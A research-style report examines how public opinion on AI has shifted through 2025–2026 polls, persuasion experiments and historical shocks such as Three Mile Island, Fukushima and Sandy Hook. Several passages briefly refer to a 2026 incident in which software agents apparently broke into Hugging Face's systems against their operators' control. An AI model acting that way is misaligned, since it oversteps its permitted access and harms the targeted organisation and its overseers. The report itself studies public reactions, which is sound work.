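The polls of 2025 and 2026 fit the accumulation view better than its rivals. Attitudes worsened over many months, before any of the summer's incidents, and on several pollsters' questions. Excitement fell steeply among young people who use AI daily. The salience of AI stayed low by Gallup's measure, and the largest shifts in opinion concerned something that can appear near people's homes.

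Opinion in Wisconsin fits that view poorly, because it changed much faster than people could plausibly have gained experience, and along party lines. People seem more likely to have learned from politicians and campaigners how to interpret data centres. This gives some support to Elmore's claim that interpretation matters, although the subject was electricity and water rather than dangerous AI, and most of the people interpreting it were not worried about extinction.

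The preparation view can also explain why the break-in changed so little. Elmore's condition is that an event must confirm something people already believe would be a sign of danger. By July 2026 many Americans disliked AI, but they were worried about jobs, schools, bills and the environment. News that software agents had got into another software company's systems confirmed none of these worries. People who had spent years expecting AI to escape its operators' control may have reacted strongly, but if they are only a few per cent of the population, a national poll would hardly show it.

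The events of 2026 rule out only a strong version of the single-event view, which holds that any widely reported case of AI acting against its operators is enough to turn the public. The break-in killed nobody, and ordinary people could not see it for themselves, so those who expect a disaster to change opinion can fairly say that there has not been one. But opinion was already well into its turn by the summer, so they can't cite the summer as the beginning.

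The break-in also competed for attention with a war and record concern about inflation. An incident that drew little notice in 2026 might have drawn more in a quieter year, but no poll can show what would have happened without the war. These polls also cannot separate the effect of the break-in from that of the later incidents and the calls for a slowdown, because all of them came between Pew's July and October rounds.

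It may also be too early to judge. Pew's first poll after ChatGPT's launch showed no change either, and the rise in concern appeared only in the next one, eight months later. The equivalent poll after the break-in at Hugging Face would come in the spring of 2027. If hostility has by then risen much faster than the usual pre-July rate of a point or so a month, the summer of 2026 will look more important than it did in November.

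## Experiments that show people a warning or a demonstration

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single piece of news, which the polls of 2026 could not. In the studies so far, people who read or hear a warning about AI usually rate its dangers somewhat higher immediately afterwards, while people who try a chatbot tend to like AI more. Almost none of the researchers checked later whether the change had lasted.

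### A talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at their own event, a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

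About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

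The less people had heard about the subject, the more their estimates rose. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing.

| Heard about AI extinction risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

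Nine of the fifteen newcomers (60%) became more worried. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample of a larger group, the true share in that group could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. Two of the self-described experts (20%) became less worried. If two people changed their minds at random, both would become less worried one time in four.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares began, its average estimate was already 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Even the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, so they were probably more open to the argument than people who would have skipped the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not convince them. The results therefore can't show what share of Americans would respond as the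 newcomers did.

There was no control group either. Chance is unlikely to explain the shift, since 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided towards raising it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. But some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the form was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the talk. People who found the talk a revelation may have decided they had known little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

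A control group would have heard a talk on something else and answered the same questions. *Just the Facts* (2026) uses one to test whether conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Some participants discuss their theory with the AI, and the control group discusses an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. If belief falls equally in both groups, the AI's arguments can't be the reason.

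Other before-and-after tests have found similar changes in less committed audiences. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one of several articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This 6.8-point rise is close to the 6.4 points at Harvard, so a news item may move ordinary people about as much as an hour with an author moves people who came to hear him. The comparison is rough because the two studies worded their questions differently. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned after a three-minute explainer.

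Existential Risk Observatory did not investigate how long the effect lasted, and Kestin and Soares report no later survey.

### Randomised tests of warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three much larger experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

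The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average rating was 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. A 0.25-point difference is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On a scale of 1 to 10, the third experiment found a difference of 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons made.

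Hoes and Gilardi tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of it. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, even when they had just read five headlines about catastrophe. The researchers report no later measurement of these views.

The tone of a warning may affect what people want done about the danger. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about existential risk. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. Among readers of the article that covered only the dangers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. That article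 also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though its lead over the others could be chance. Readers found it more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. Each tone was represented by only one article, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and the summary mentions no follow-up.

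People who work on AI may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each a randomly chosen passage to read. Three of the passages were warnings, including one by Russell and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to rule out chance, and the dramatic scenario raised it no more than the article did. Only 87 people got as far as the readings, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure whether opinions stayed the same afterwards.

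### Why warnings have not mobilised the public

Years of warnings from famous scientists have not produced a mass movement, which is puzzling if a few headlines can make people take the risk more seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations. First, people avoid reminders of death, and when they get one they defend what they already believe. Second, they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Third, they respond best to what they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films give people images of a takeover but also make it seem like fiction.

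*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a first AI disaster could make later warnings more effective by giving people something to compare them with.

Their search data fit this argument. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when researchers and executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked at length with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply at the same time. This is one episode, and people search for many things they never act on, but it suggests that Raine's death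 drew more interest to regulation than the statement had.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling reasons in each set to take actions such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

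The test ranks messages but doesn't show that any of them works. The ranking could be the same whether every message persuaded people to sign a petition or none did. Nobody checked later whether respondents had done anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even jobs, the winning theme, might not lead to political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the three psychological mechanisms apply to AI. The randomised studies give some evidence against the first, that reminders of death make people reject the message. The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk more than the other articles did, whereas this mechanism should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged. Perhaps people accept the danger when someone asks them to read about it,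 then go back to caring more about their jobs and their children.

A real incident may make a distant danger easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants continuously rated a script about AI risk. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the consultancy replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and reported that the new version had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

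Engagious gives no figures and reports no later test. It also had no control group and changed other parts of the script. Still, its result suggests one reason why the break-in hardly showed in national polls. The story could alarm people once someone explained it, but few had heard it.

### Letting people see what AI can do

Direct experience of AI seems to have the opposite effect from a warning, at least at first. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks resembling office work, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it, then asked everyone about AI.

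People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI, for themselves and in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, even though they had just seen ChatGPT do office work. But they became more supportive of government retraining schemes, which Haslberger and colleagues interpret as concern for other people's jobs.

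This result counts against the expectation that a display of AI's abilities will frighten people. But the participants saw a helpful product and got useful answers for themselves. A demonstration of an AI breaking into a bank might have had a different effect. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% never used them, so complete newcomers might also have reacted more strongly. Participants answered the questions right after the tasks, and no later round was reported. Young Americans who use AI daily have since become much less excited about it, so people's reactions to a good first half-hour with a chatbot are a poor guide to how they will feel after years of use.

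*ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* reports on a Danish survey that asked 5,899 adults about AI in healthcare in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and asked the same people again two years later. They became more cautious overall. But among people who had been undecided in 2022, those who had since used ChatGPT were more likely than non-users to see more benefits than risks. Participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and people who choose to try a new tool may already be more inclined to like it.

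Showing an event on video isn't necessarily more alarming than describing it in writing. Existential Risk Observatory found that videos raised estimates of extinction risk more than articles did, but the videos and articles had different content. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions in an experiment on international relations. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response, which the researchers had expected it to do.

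### Why a real event could have a smaller or larger effect

Experiments overstate the effect of news that people can ignore, because everyone in the experiment is shown it. Suppose an account of an AI accident makes 12% of readers more worried, but in ordinary life only 15% of adults follow the story. The national share of worried people would rise by less than 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a poll of 1,000 people. A deadly accident that nearly everyone heard about could have almost the full 12-point effect.

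Experiments also usually present only one side. After a real accident, the company would give its account, rival experts would argue about the cause, and politicians would take positions. These responses could make the effect on opinion weaker or much larger than in an experiment. Wisconsin Democrats, for example, turned sharply against data centres. If politicians and campaigners caused much of that shift, they changed opinion more than a few headlines probably would.

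An experiment can also overstate or understate the effect of news coverage. It measures opinion minutes after a single exposure, when the effect is probably strongest, but news coverage repeats the message. Suppose that each week of coverage makes another 2% of people worried, and that half of the total effect fades before the next week. The increase would level off at about 4 points, twice the effect of one exposure. Four weeks after the coverage stopped, only a quarter of a point would be left. If nothing faded, ten weeks of coverage would add 20 points. Without follow-up surveys, nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

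Experiments may understate the effect of a disaster for other reasons. Headlines cannot reproduce the death of a neighbour or the loss of someone's savings. Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier research on automation in which information often failed to change people's behaviour but real exposure to the technology did. Many participants have also heard warnings about AI before, so even a control group that sees no headlines includes people worried by earlier news.

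Participants also usually read alone and have no reason to think their friends are reading the same article. If Yudkowsky and Kuran are right that people speak up about a danger when they know others have seen it too, a public disaster could have an effect that this kind of experiment doesn't capture.

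## What shocks in other fields did to opinion, and what was predicted at the time

Of seven famous shocks in other fields, when a whole country heard the same news at once, only two clearly caused a large change in opinion that lasted at least a year. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism a leading concern for several years, and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 turned many Japanese against nuclear power for about a decade. In most of the other cases, commentators at the time predicted a larger change in opinion than polls later showed.

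### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Essays on AI often use "Sputnik moment" to mean an event that frightens a complacent public into action, and some people at the time expected Sputnik to have that effect. Popular Science's *NASA almost never existed* quotes Charles Brewton, an aide to Democrats in Congress, who predicted that the issue would "clobber the Republicans" and make Lyndon Johnson president. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky", according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*.

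The polls of those months do not show a panic. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) summarises a talk in which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later. In one, by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13% of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. American Heritage cites a Gallup finding that half of Americans believed the Soviets were in the lead. That is close to the 49% in the Opinion Research poll who thought their country was behind, nearly three-quarters of whom expected it to catch up.

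Many people were complacent. In a Minnesota newspaper's poll, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success, but it took nearly four months. In Baltimore, only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and that share hardly changed after weeks of coverage.

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Politicians judged the public mood by the newspapers, which were full of alarm from politicians and experts. The historian Roger Launius also told Space.com that panic did not overcome the nation. By contrast, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that Americans widely accepted Soviet claims of superiority. However, it was an informal analysis from less than two weeks after the launch, when coverage was heaviest.

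How long any change in opinion lasted is unknown, because pollsters did not repeat the same questions. The policy response did last, and within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education. Brewton was partly right. The Democrats made big gains in 1958, though a recession also helped them, but Johnson lost the party's 1960 nomination to John F. Kennedy. Leaders who believed the public was alarmed acted on that belief, so a new law after a shock is poor evidence that opinion changed.

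### Three Mile Island, 1979

A reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident caused no apparent harm to anyone's health, but almost everyone heard about it, even abroad. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese knew of it. Opponents of nuclear power expected it to win the public over.

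Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the nine months after the accident. In the Harris poll, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident. The lead fell to 1 point soon afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. It disappeared around the time a presidential commission published its report in October, then recovered to 12 in January 1980. Changes in the lead exaggerate how many people changed their minds, because each person who switches sides counts twice. The share opposed rose by only 7 points over the nine months.

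Beliefs about safety barely changed. A week after the Three Mile Island accident, 30% called nuclear plants "not so safe", up 2 points from October 1978. A majority already opposed having a plant in their own community that October, and a poll shortly after the accident found virtually the same result. Sympathy for the antinuclear movement rose by 4 points. A year later, the activist Richard Pollock said in The Christian Science Monitor's *What's happened since TMI*, "It is almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred."

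People's own accounts suggested a much larger effect. According to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% told one pollster that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power. Presumably some of them still supported it, but less firmly, and others had opposed it all along. Asking people whether an event changed their minds is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their opinions before and after it.

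Both sides could also claim public support, depending on which poll question they cited. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of temporarily halting new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% disapproved of licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. Across twelve such questions, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much the wording reassured respondents.

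Some people who write about warning shots for AI cite Three Mile Island as proof that a near-disaster can transform opinion. Opinion in the first weeks after the accident supports this claim, and the longer history partly supports it. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap (1994) reviewed three decades of polls and found that opposition to new nuclear plants overtook support in the early 1980s and stayed ahead, a shift that anyone judging the accident's effect in January 1980 would have missed.

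But support was already falling before the accident. Harris polls found that supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s and by two to one in October 1978. Building costs also soared, and by 1982 Americans saw no need for new plants, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. The accident probably accelerated a decline that also had other causes. Forty years after the accident, Gallup (2019) found 49% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 49% against.

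### *The Day After*, 1983

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to about 100 million people. The broadcast is the best historical test of whether a vivid demonstration changes public opinion, because both sides of the nuclear debate had predicted its effects and researchers had surveys ready.

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, thought the film would win them supporters. One boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue" (Overpeck 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). William Rusher, publisher of the conservative *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The White House was worried enough to prepare talking points for friendly columnists, a guide for military base commanders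 and a hotline to Defense Department officials, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis. Doctors who supported disarmament kept the next day free to treat distraught viewers, but the help lines received few calls.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after The Day After*, surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after the film aired. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change, and no new antinuclear movement followed. The film unexpectedly helped President Reagan, whose weapons policies it seemed to criticise. Overpeck also cites a poll in *Time* in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose after the film.

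Powell found a question that pollsters for *Time* had repeated through 1983. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June, 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film. The shootdown, a real but non-nuclear event, had apparently moved opinion more than the most-watched television film ever made.

The film may have had little effect because so many people already agreed with it. Polls in 1982 had put support for a freeze as high as eight in ten, and by September 1983, 86% of Americans worried at least a little about nuclear war. Overpeck describes a news programme that followed two families, one for disarmament and one against. Both thought the film favoured disarmament, and it confirmed what each already believed.

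Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects when they asked about other things. They interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and more people intended to take part in antinuclear activities, even though people were less confident that their own actions could help. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could also have made anyone think more about nuclear war.

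Powell's polls also suggest that nuclear war became more salient. In the early December poll, 18% named nuclear war or a related subject as the country's top concern, while 52% named the economy. The 18% was twice the average for the year, though that average combines differently worded questions. The film and the events around it seem to have made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks, without changing what they wanted the government to do.

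These results contradict the film's reputation. Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a case of fear moving the public, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has called it arguably the most effective public service announcement in history. A scholar interviewed in WGBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), however, described only a "nominal shift in public opinion". The film's most important effect may have been on Reagan, who wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell thinks it contributed to Reagan's later willingness to negotiate, though Overpeck found no immediate change in his policy.

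The 1987 television series *Amerika* depicted a Soviet occupation under the United Nations flag. William Adams, one of the researchers who had studied *The Day After*, interviewed viewers before and after it aired. The share who thought the United Nations was doing a good job went from 49% to 50%, according to EPPC (1987), which reports his figures second-hand.

### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Western defenders of nuclear power immediately argued that their own reactors had a safer design. In effect, they were predicting that people elsewhere would have no reason to change their minds.

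The predictions seem to have been roughly right in the United States. According to Bisconti Research, support for nuclear energy dipped slightly and was higher by the autumn, while confidence in the safety of American plants rose. Bisconti has long worked for the nuclear industry as a consultancy, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But a small reaction is plausible, because nearly all the fallout was on another continent and many Americans had already turned against new plants.

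In Italy, by contrast, more than 70% of voters supported each of three proposals to restrict nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl explosion. Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. The referendum shows that opposition lasted beyond the initial alarm, but not how many people had changed their minds, because there was no earlier vote to compare it with.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

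After the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, commentators wrote that the country would never be the same. In *Time*, Roger Rosenblatt hoped that the attacks might end "the age of irony". Others expected a long period of national unity.

At first the polls seemed to prove them right. GZERO Media reports that 92% of Americans supported the decision to invade Afghanistan that October and that trust in government reached its highest level in three decades. In Gallup's poll a month after the attacks, an unprecedented 46% named terrorism as the country's top problem. It was still one of the more common answers during the 2004 election campaign, but by August 2026 fewer than 1% gave it.

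Personal fear faded much faster. Gallup has long asked Americans whether they worry that they or someone in their family will become a victim of terrorism. In April 2000, 24% were very or somewhat worried. The share rose to 59% in early October 2001, then fell to 35% by the end of November. It has mostly been between about 30% and 50% since.

Whether that counts as a lasting change depends on the starting point. The figure is clearly higher than in 2000, but not higher than in 1995 and 1996, when Gallup got between 35% and 42% in the year or so after the Oklahoma City bombing. The longer series suggests that the attacks revived a worry that had been fading, though a comparison with 2000 alone would suggest that they permanently changed Americans' sense of danger.

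### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Three reactors melted down and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Analysts at the bank UBS thought no accident had damaged nuclear power's credibility more. Someone judging by Three Mile Island might have expected public support for nuclear power to recover much of its loss within a year.

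A few weeks later, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought of it before the accident.

| Country | In favour before, as recalled | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 62% | 39% |
| France | 66% | 58% |
| Germany | 34% | 26% |
| United States | 53% | 47% |

The "before" figures rely on people's memories of their former opinions, which people don't remember well. Gallup has a better measure for the United States, where it had asked its usual question in the week before the accident. Support for nuclear energy was 57% both then and a year later. It then fell to 44% by 2016, although there had been no new accident.

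In Japan the change lasted much longer than after any previous accident elsewhere. For over a decade, most Japanese opposed restarting the country's reactors. A poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority in favour in February 2023, after the war in Ukraine had pushed up the price of imported fuel.

In Germany, the 2011 Fukushima accident changed policy more than public opinion. Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the country's reactors in 2010. Within days of the accident it ordered the oldest to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. By then the law no longer had majority support. A poll that month for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

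### Sandy Hook, 2012

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Many politicians and columnists said this shooting would be different because the victims were so young. But opinion on gun control had hardly moved after a gunman killed 12 people in a Colorado cinema that July.

Both were partly right. Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales, up from 43% in October 2011. That fell to 49% by October 2013 and 47% a year later. The jump was also confined to this general question. Support for banning assault rifles, such as the one the gunman used, was 44%, compared with 43% the year before. In April 2013 the Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers, although about nine in ten Americans supported them.

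### How quickly opinion returned

Few of these events have the same question before, just after and well after. The table shows those that come closest.

| Event | Question | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Lead for building more plants | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points after nine months |
| *The Day After* | Worry "a lot" about nuclear war | 59% | 60% | Slightly lower by 1985 |
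| 11 September | Worry about being a victim of terrorism | 24% | 59% | 35% after eleven weeks |
| Sandy Hook | Want stricter laws on gun sales | 43% | 58% | 49% after ten months |

After Sandy Hook, 9 points of the 15-point rise had disappeared within ten months. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every seven and a half months, which would have left only 2 points by October 2014. The poll still showed 4. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it fits a pattern also seen in the terrorism figures, where most of the rise disappeared quickly and the rest stayed.

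Support for nuclear power fell, partly recovered, and fell again after the Three Mile Island accident. Nearly three-quarters of the lost lead had returned by August, but a single report then reversed that recovery. A poll in August would therefore have suggested that the accident had a much smaller effect than a poll in October would have.

### What the lasting changes have in common

People who already worry about a danger have less room to become more worried. That could explain why *The Day After* had little effect, and why Americans did not turn further against a local nuclear plant after Three Mile Island. The largest changes came where few people had been worried, as with terrorism in 2000, or where most had supported nuclear power, as in Japan. This counts against the view that prepared people react most strongly. Defenders of that view can reply that prepared people act instead of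 changing their minds, as German and Italian opponents of nuclear power did when they got the chance. Many Americans already think AI does more harm than good, so an accident may change how highly they rank the problem more than whether they think AI is harmful.

National politics explains how governments responded to Fukushima better than public opinion does. In the WIN-Gallup poll, support for nuclear energy fell by 8 points in both Germany and France, which are about equally far from Fukushima, but Germany closed its reactors while France kept running its own. Germany had a strong Green party, an earlier law to phase out nuclear power, and an important state election sixteen days after the accident, in which the Greens won enough votes to lead the state government.

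Repeated events are a better-supported explanation for why changes in opinion last. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans wanting stricter gun laws rose to 67% after a school shooting in Florida in 2018 and to 66% after another in Texas in 2022. It fell after each peak but stayed above its 2011 level of 43%, and it was 56% in 2023 and 2024. Wars and security alerts kept terrorism in the news after 2001, and the Japanese heard about evacuees and contaminated water for years after the Fukushima accident. GZERO Media describes a similar pattern in the share of Americans who name the government as the top problem. That share rose 9 points to 29% after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and new conflicts raised it to 32% five years later.

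The effect of repeated shocks is also hard to separate from a trend. Support for stricter gun laws might have risen after 2011 even without any particular shooting, as Democrats became more united on the issue. The evidence from Italy is slightly clearer. Its government was planning new reactors when the Fukushima accident happened, and three months later 94% of those who voted in a referendum rejected them, though many supporters of nuclear power stayed at home. Some of those who voted against the reactors must have had Chernobyl in mind.

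It might also help if people can see a remedy. Powell thinks *The Day After* failed partly because it left viewers with nothing to do. But the nuclear freeze and background checks after Sandy Hook were both simple proposals with majority support, and neither kept public attention for long. A remedy may have to be carried out to make a difference. Between 2013 and 2015, Japan went nearly two years without running a reactor and avoided the blackouts some had feared. That experience could have made people more willing to keep living without nuclear power.

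A simpler explanation for Japan is that the disaster happened there. People lost their homes and farms, and everyone knew why. But Sandy Hook also happened at home, and its effect on opinion mostly faded within a year. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in sixteen ways, so seven cases are too few to show which of them matter, or how much.

### Why famous cases mislead

These seven events are on the list because people remember them, partly because they seemed to change something. Suppose 200 accidents of similar size happen and 10 of them change public opinion. Historians write about those 10 and about 5 others that were spectacular in some other way. Anyone who studied only those 15 would conclude that two in three accidents change opinion, when the true figure is one in twenty.

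People are more likely to cite shocks that changed opinion. Pew found little or no change in Americans' views on gun control after the shootings at Virginia Tech in 2007, in Tucson in 2011 and at a Colorado cinema in 2012. The shooting people cite is Sandy Hook, which did move the polls. Similarly, lists of nuclear accidents seldom include the partial meltdown of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, which most Americans have never heard of. *The Day After* is less affected by this bias, because researchers decided to study it before they knew whether it would have an effect.

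Choosing events by a rule avoids the problem. *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion* (Lian and Oneal, 1993) examined 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 on which the United States used military force. The average change in the president's approval rating was zero, even though political scientists had long believed that such crises make Americans rally round the president, and several famous ones had.

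In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro started with polls rather than events. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice in the same words, over about fifty years that included several wars and the civil rights movement. Opinion had not changed significantly on 58% of the questions.

Neither study sampled accidents or technological surprises. Presidential approval also differs from opinion on an issue, and pollsters tend to repeat questions on which they expect movement, which would make opinion look less stable than it is. But both studies suggest, as the forgotten shootings do, that large, lasting changes in opinion are rare. Even among shocks famous enough to make this list, only two in seven clearly produced a large change that lasted a year, so a forecaster's base rate for an AI accident should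 start well below that.

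## How scored forecasts of opinion change have fared

Only a few forecasts about public opinion on AI have reached their deadlines, and nearly all of them depended on two Gallup questions. In the largest test, forecasters expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to rise about fivefold in 2025, but it hardly rose. The same forecasters predicted AI's progress fairly well but badly underestimated its sales.

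### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. According to Epoch AI, 317 people forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly polls by the end of 2025.

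The organisers told the forecasters that the figure had recently been around or below 0.5%. The median forecast was 2%. The organisers settled the question by averaging Gallup's results for the last four months of 2025, which came to 0.625%.

The median was therefore 1.375 points too high, and more than three times the actual result. A forecast that repeated the average for the last four months of 2024, 0.38%, would have been off by only a quarter of a point. The rise from that average may itself be noise. If each average pools about 4,000 interviews, the margin of error on the change is roughly 0.3 points before weighting.

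Gallup's rounding makes the 0.625% result less precise than it looks. The organisers presumably averaged one month at 1% with three months marked by an asterisk, counting each asterisk as 0.5%. But an asterisk means less than 0.5%. If the true figure in those three months was nearer 0.25%, the average was about 0.44% and the forecasters' error was slightly larger.

Few issues are named by as many as 2% of Gallup's respondents. Binksmith and colleagues note that in April 2025, crime, education and race relations were each at 2%, while abortion, taxes and terrorism were each at 1%. The median forecaster in effect expected technology to overtake abortion and match crime within a year.

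A few people forecast more than 5%. Epoch AI reports that some expected attention to spike because of AI's effect on the job market and growing concern about its safety. They were partly right about what people would come to believe. Gallup found that 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Yet still no more than 1% named technology as the top problem. The mistake was to assume that people who expect job losses from AI will also rank it above prices, immigration and the government.

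The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these expectations may overestimate how much others think about AI.

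Some may also have given their mean instead of their median. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the figure will stay at 0.5% and a 15% chance that some shock will push it to 10%. Her median is 0.5%, but her mean is 1.9%. If she wrote down the mean, she would seem to expect a fourfold rise when she actually saw a small chance of a much larger one. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that most people did not think hard about the exact number and picked a round one such as 1% or 2%.

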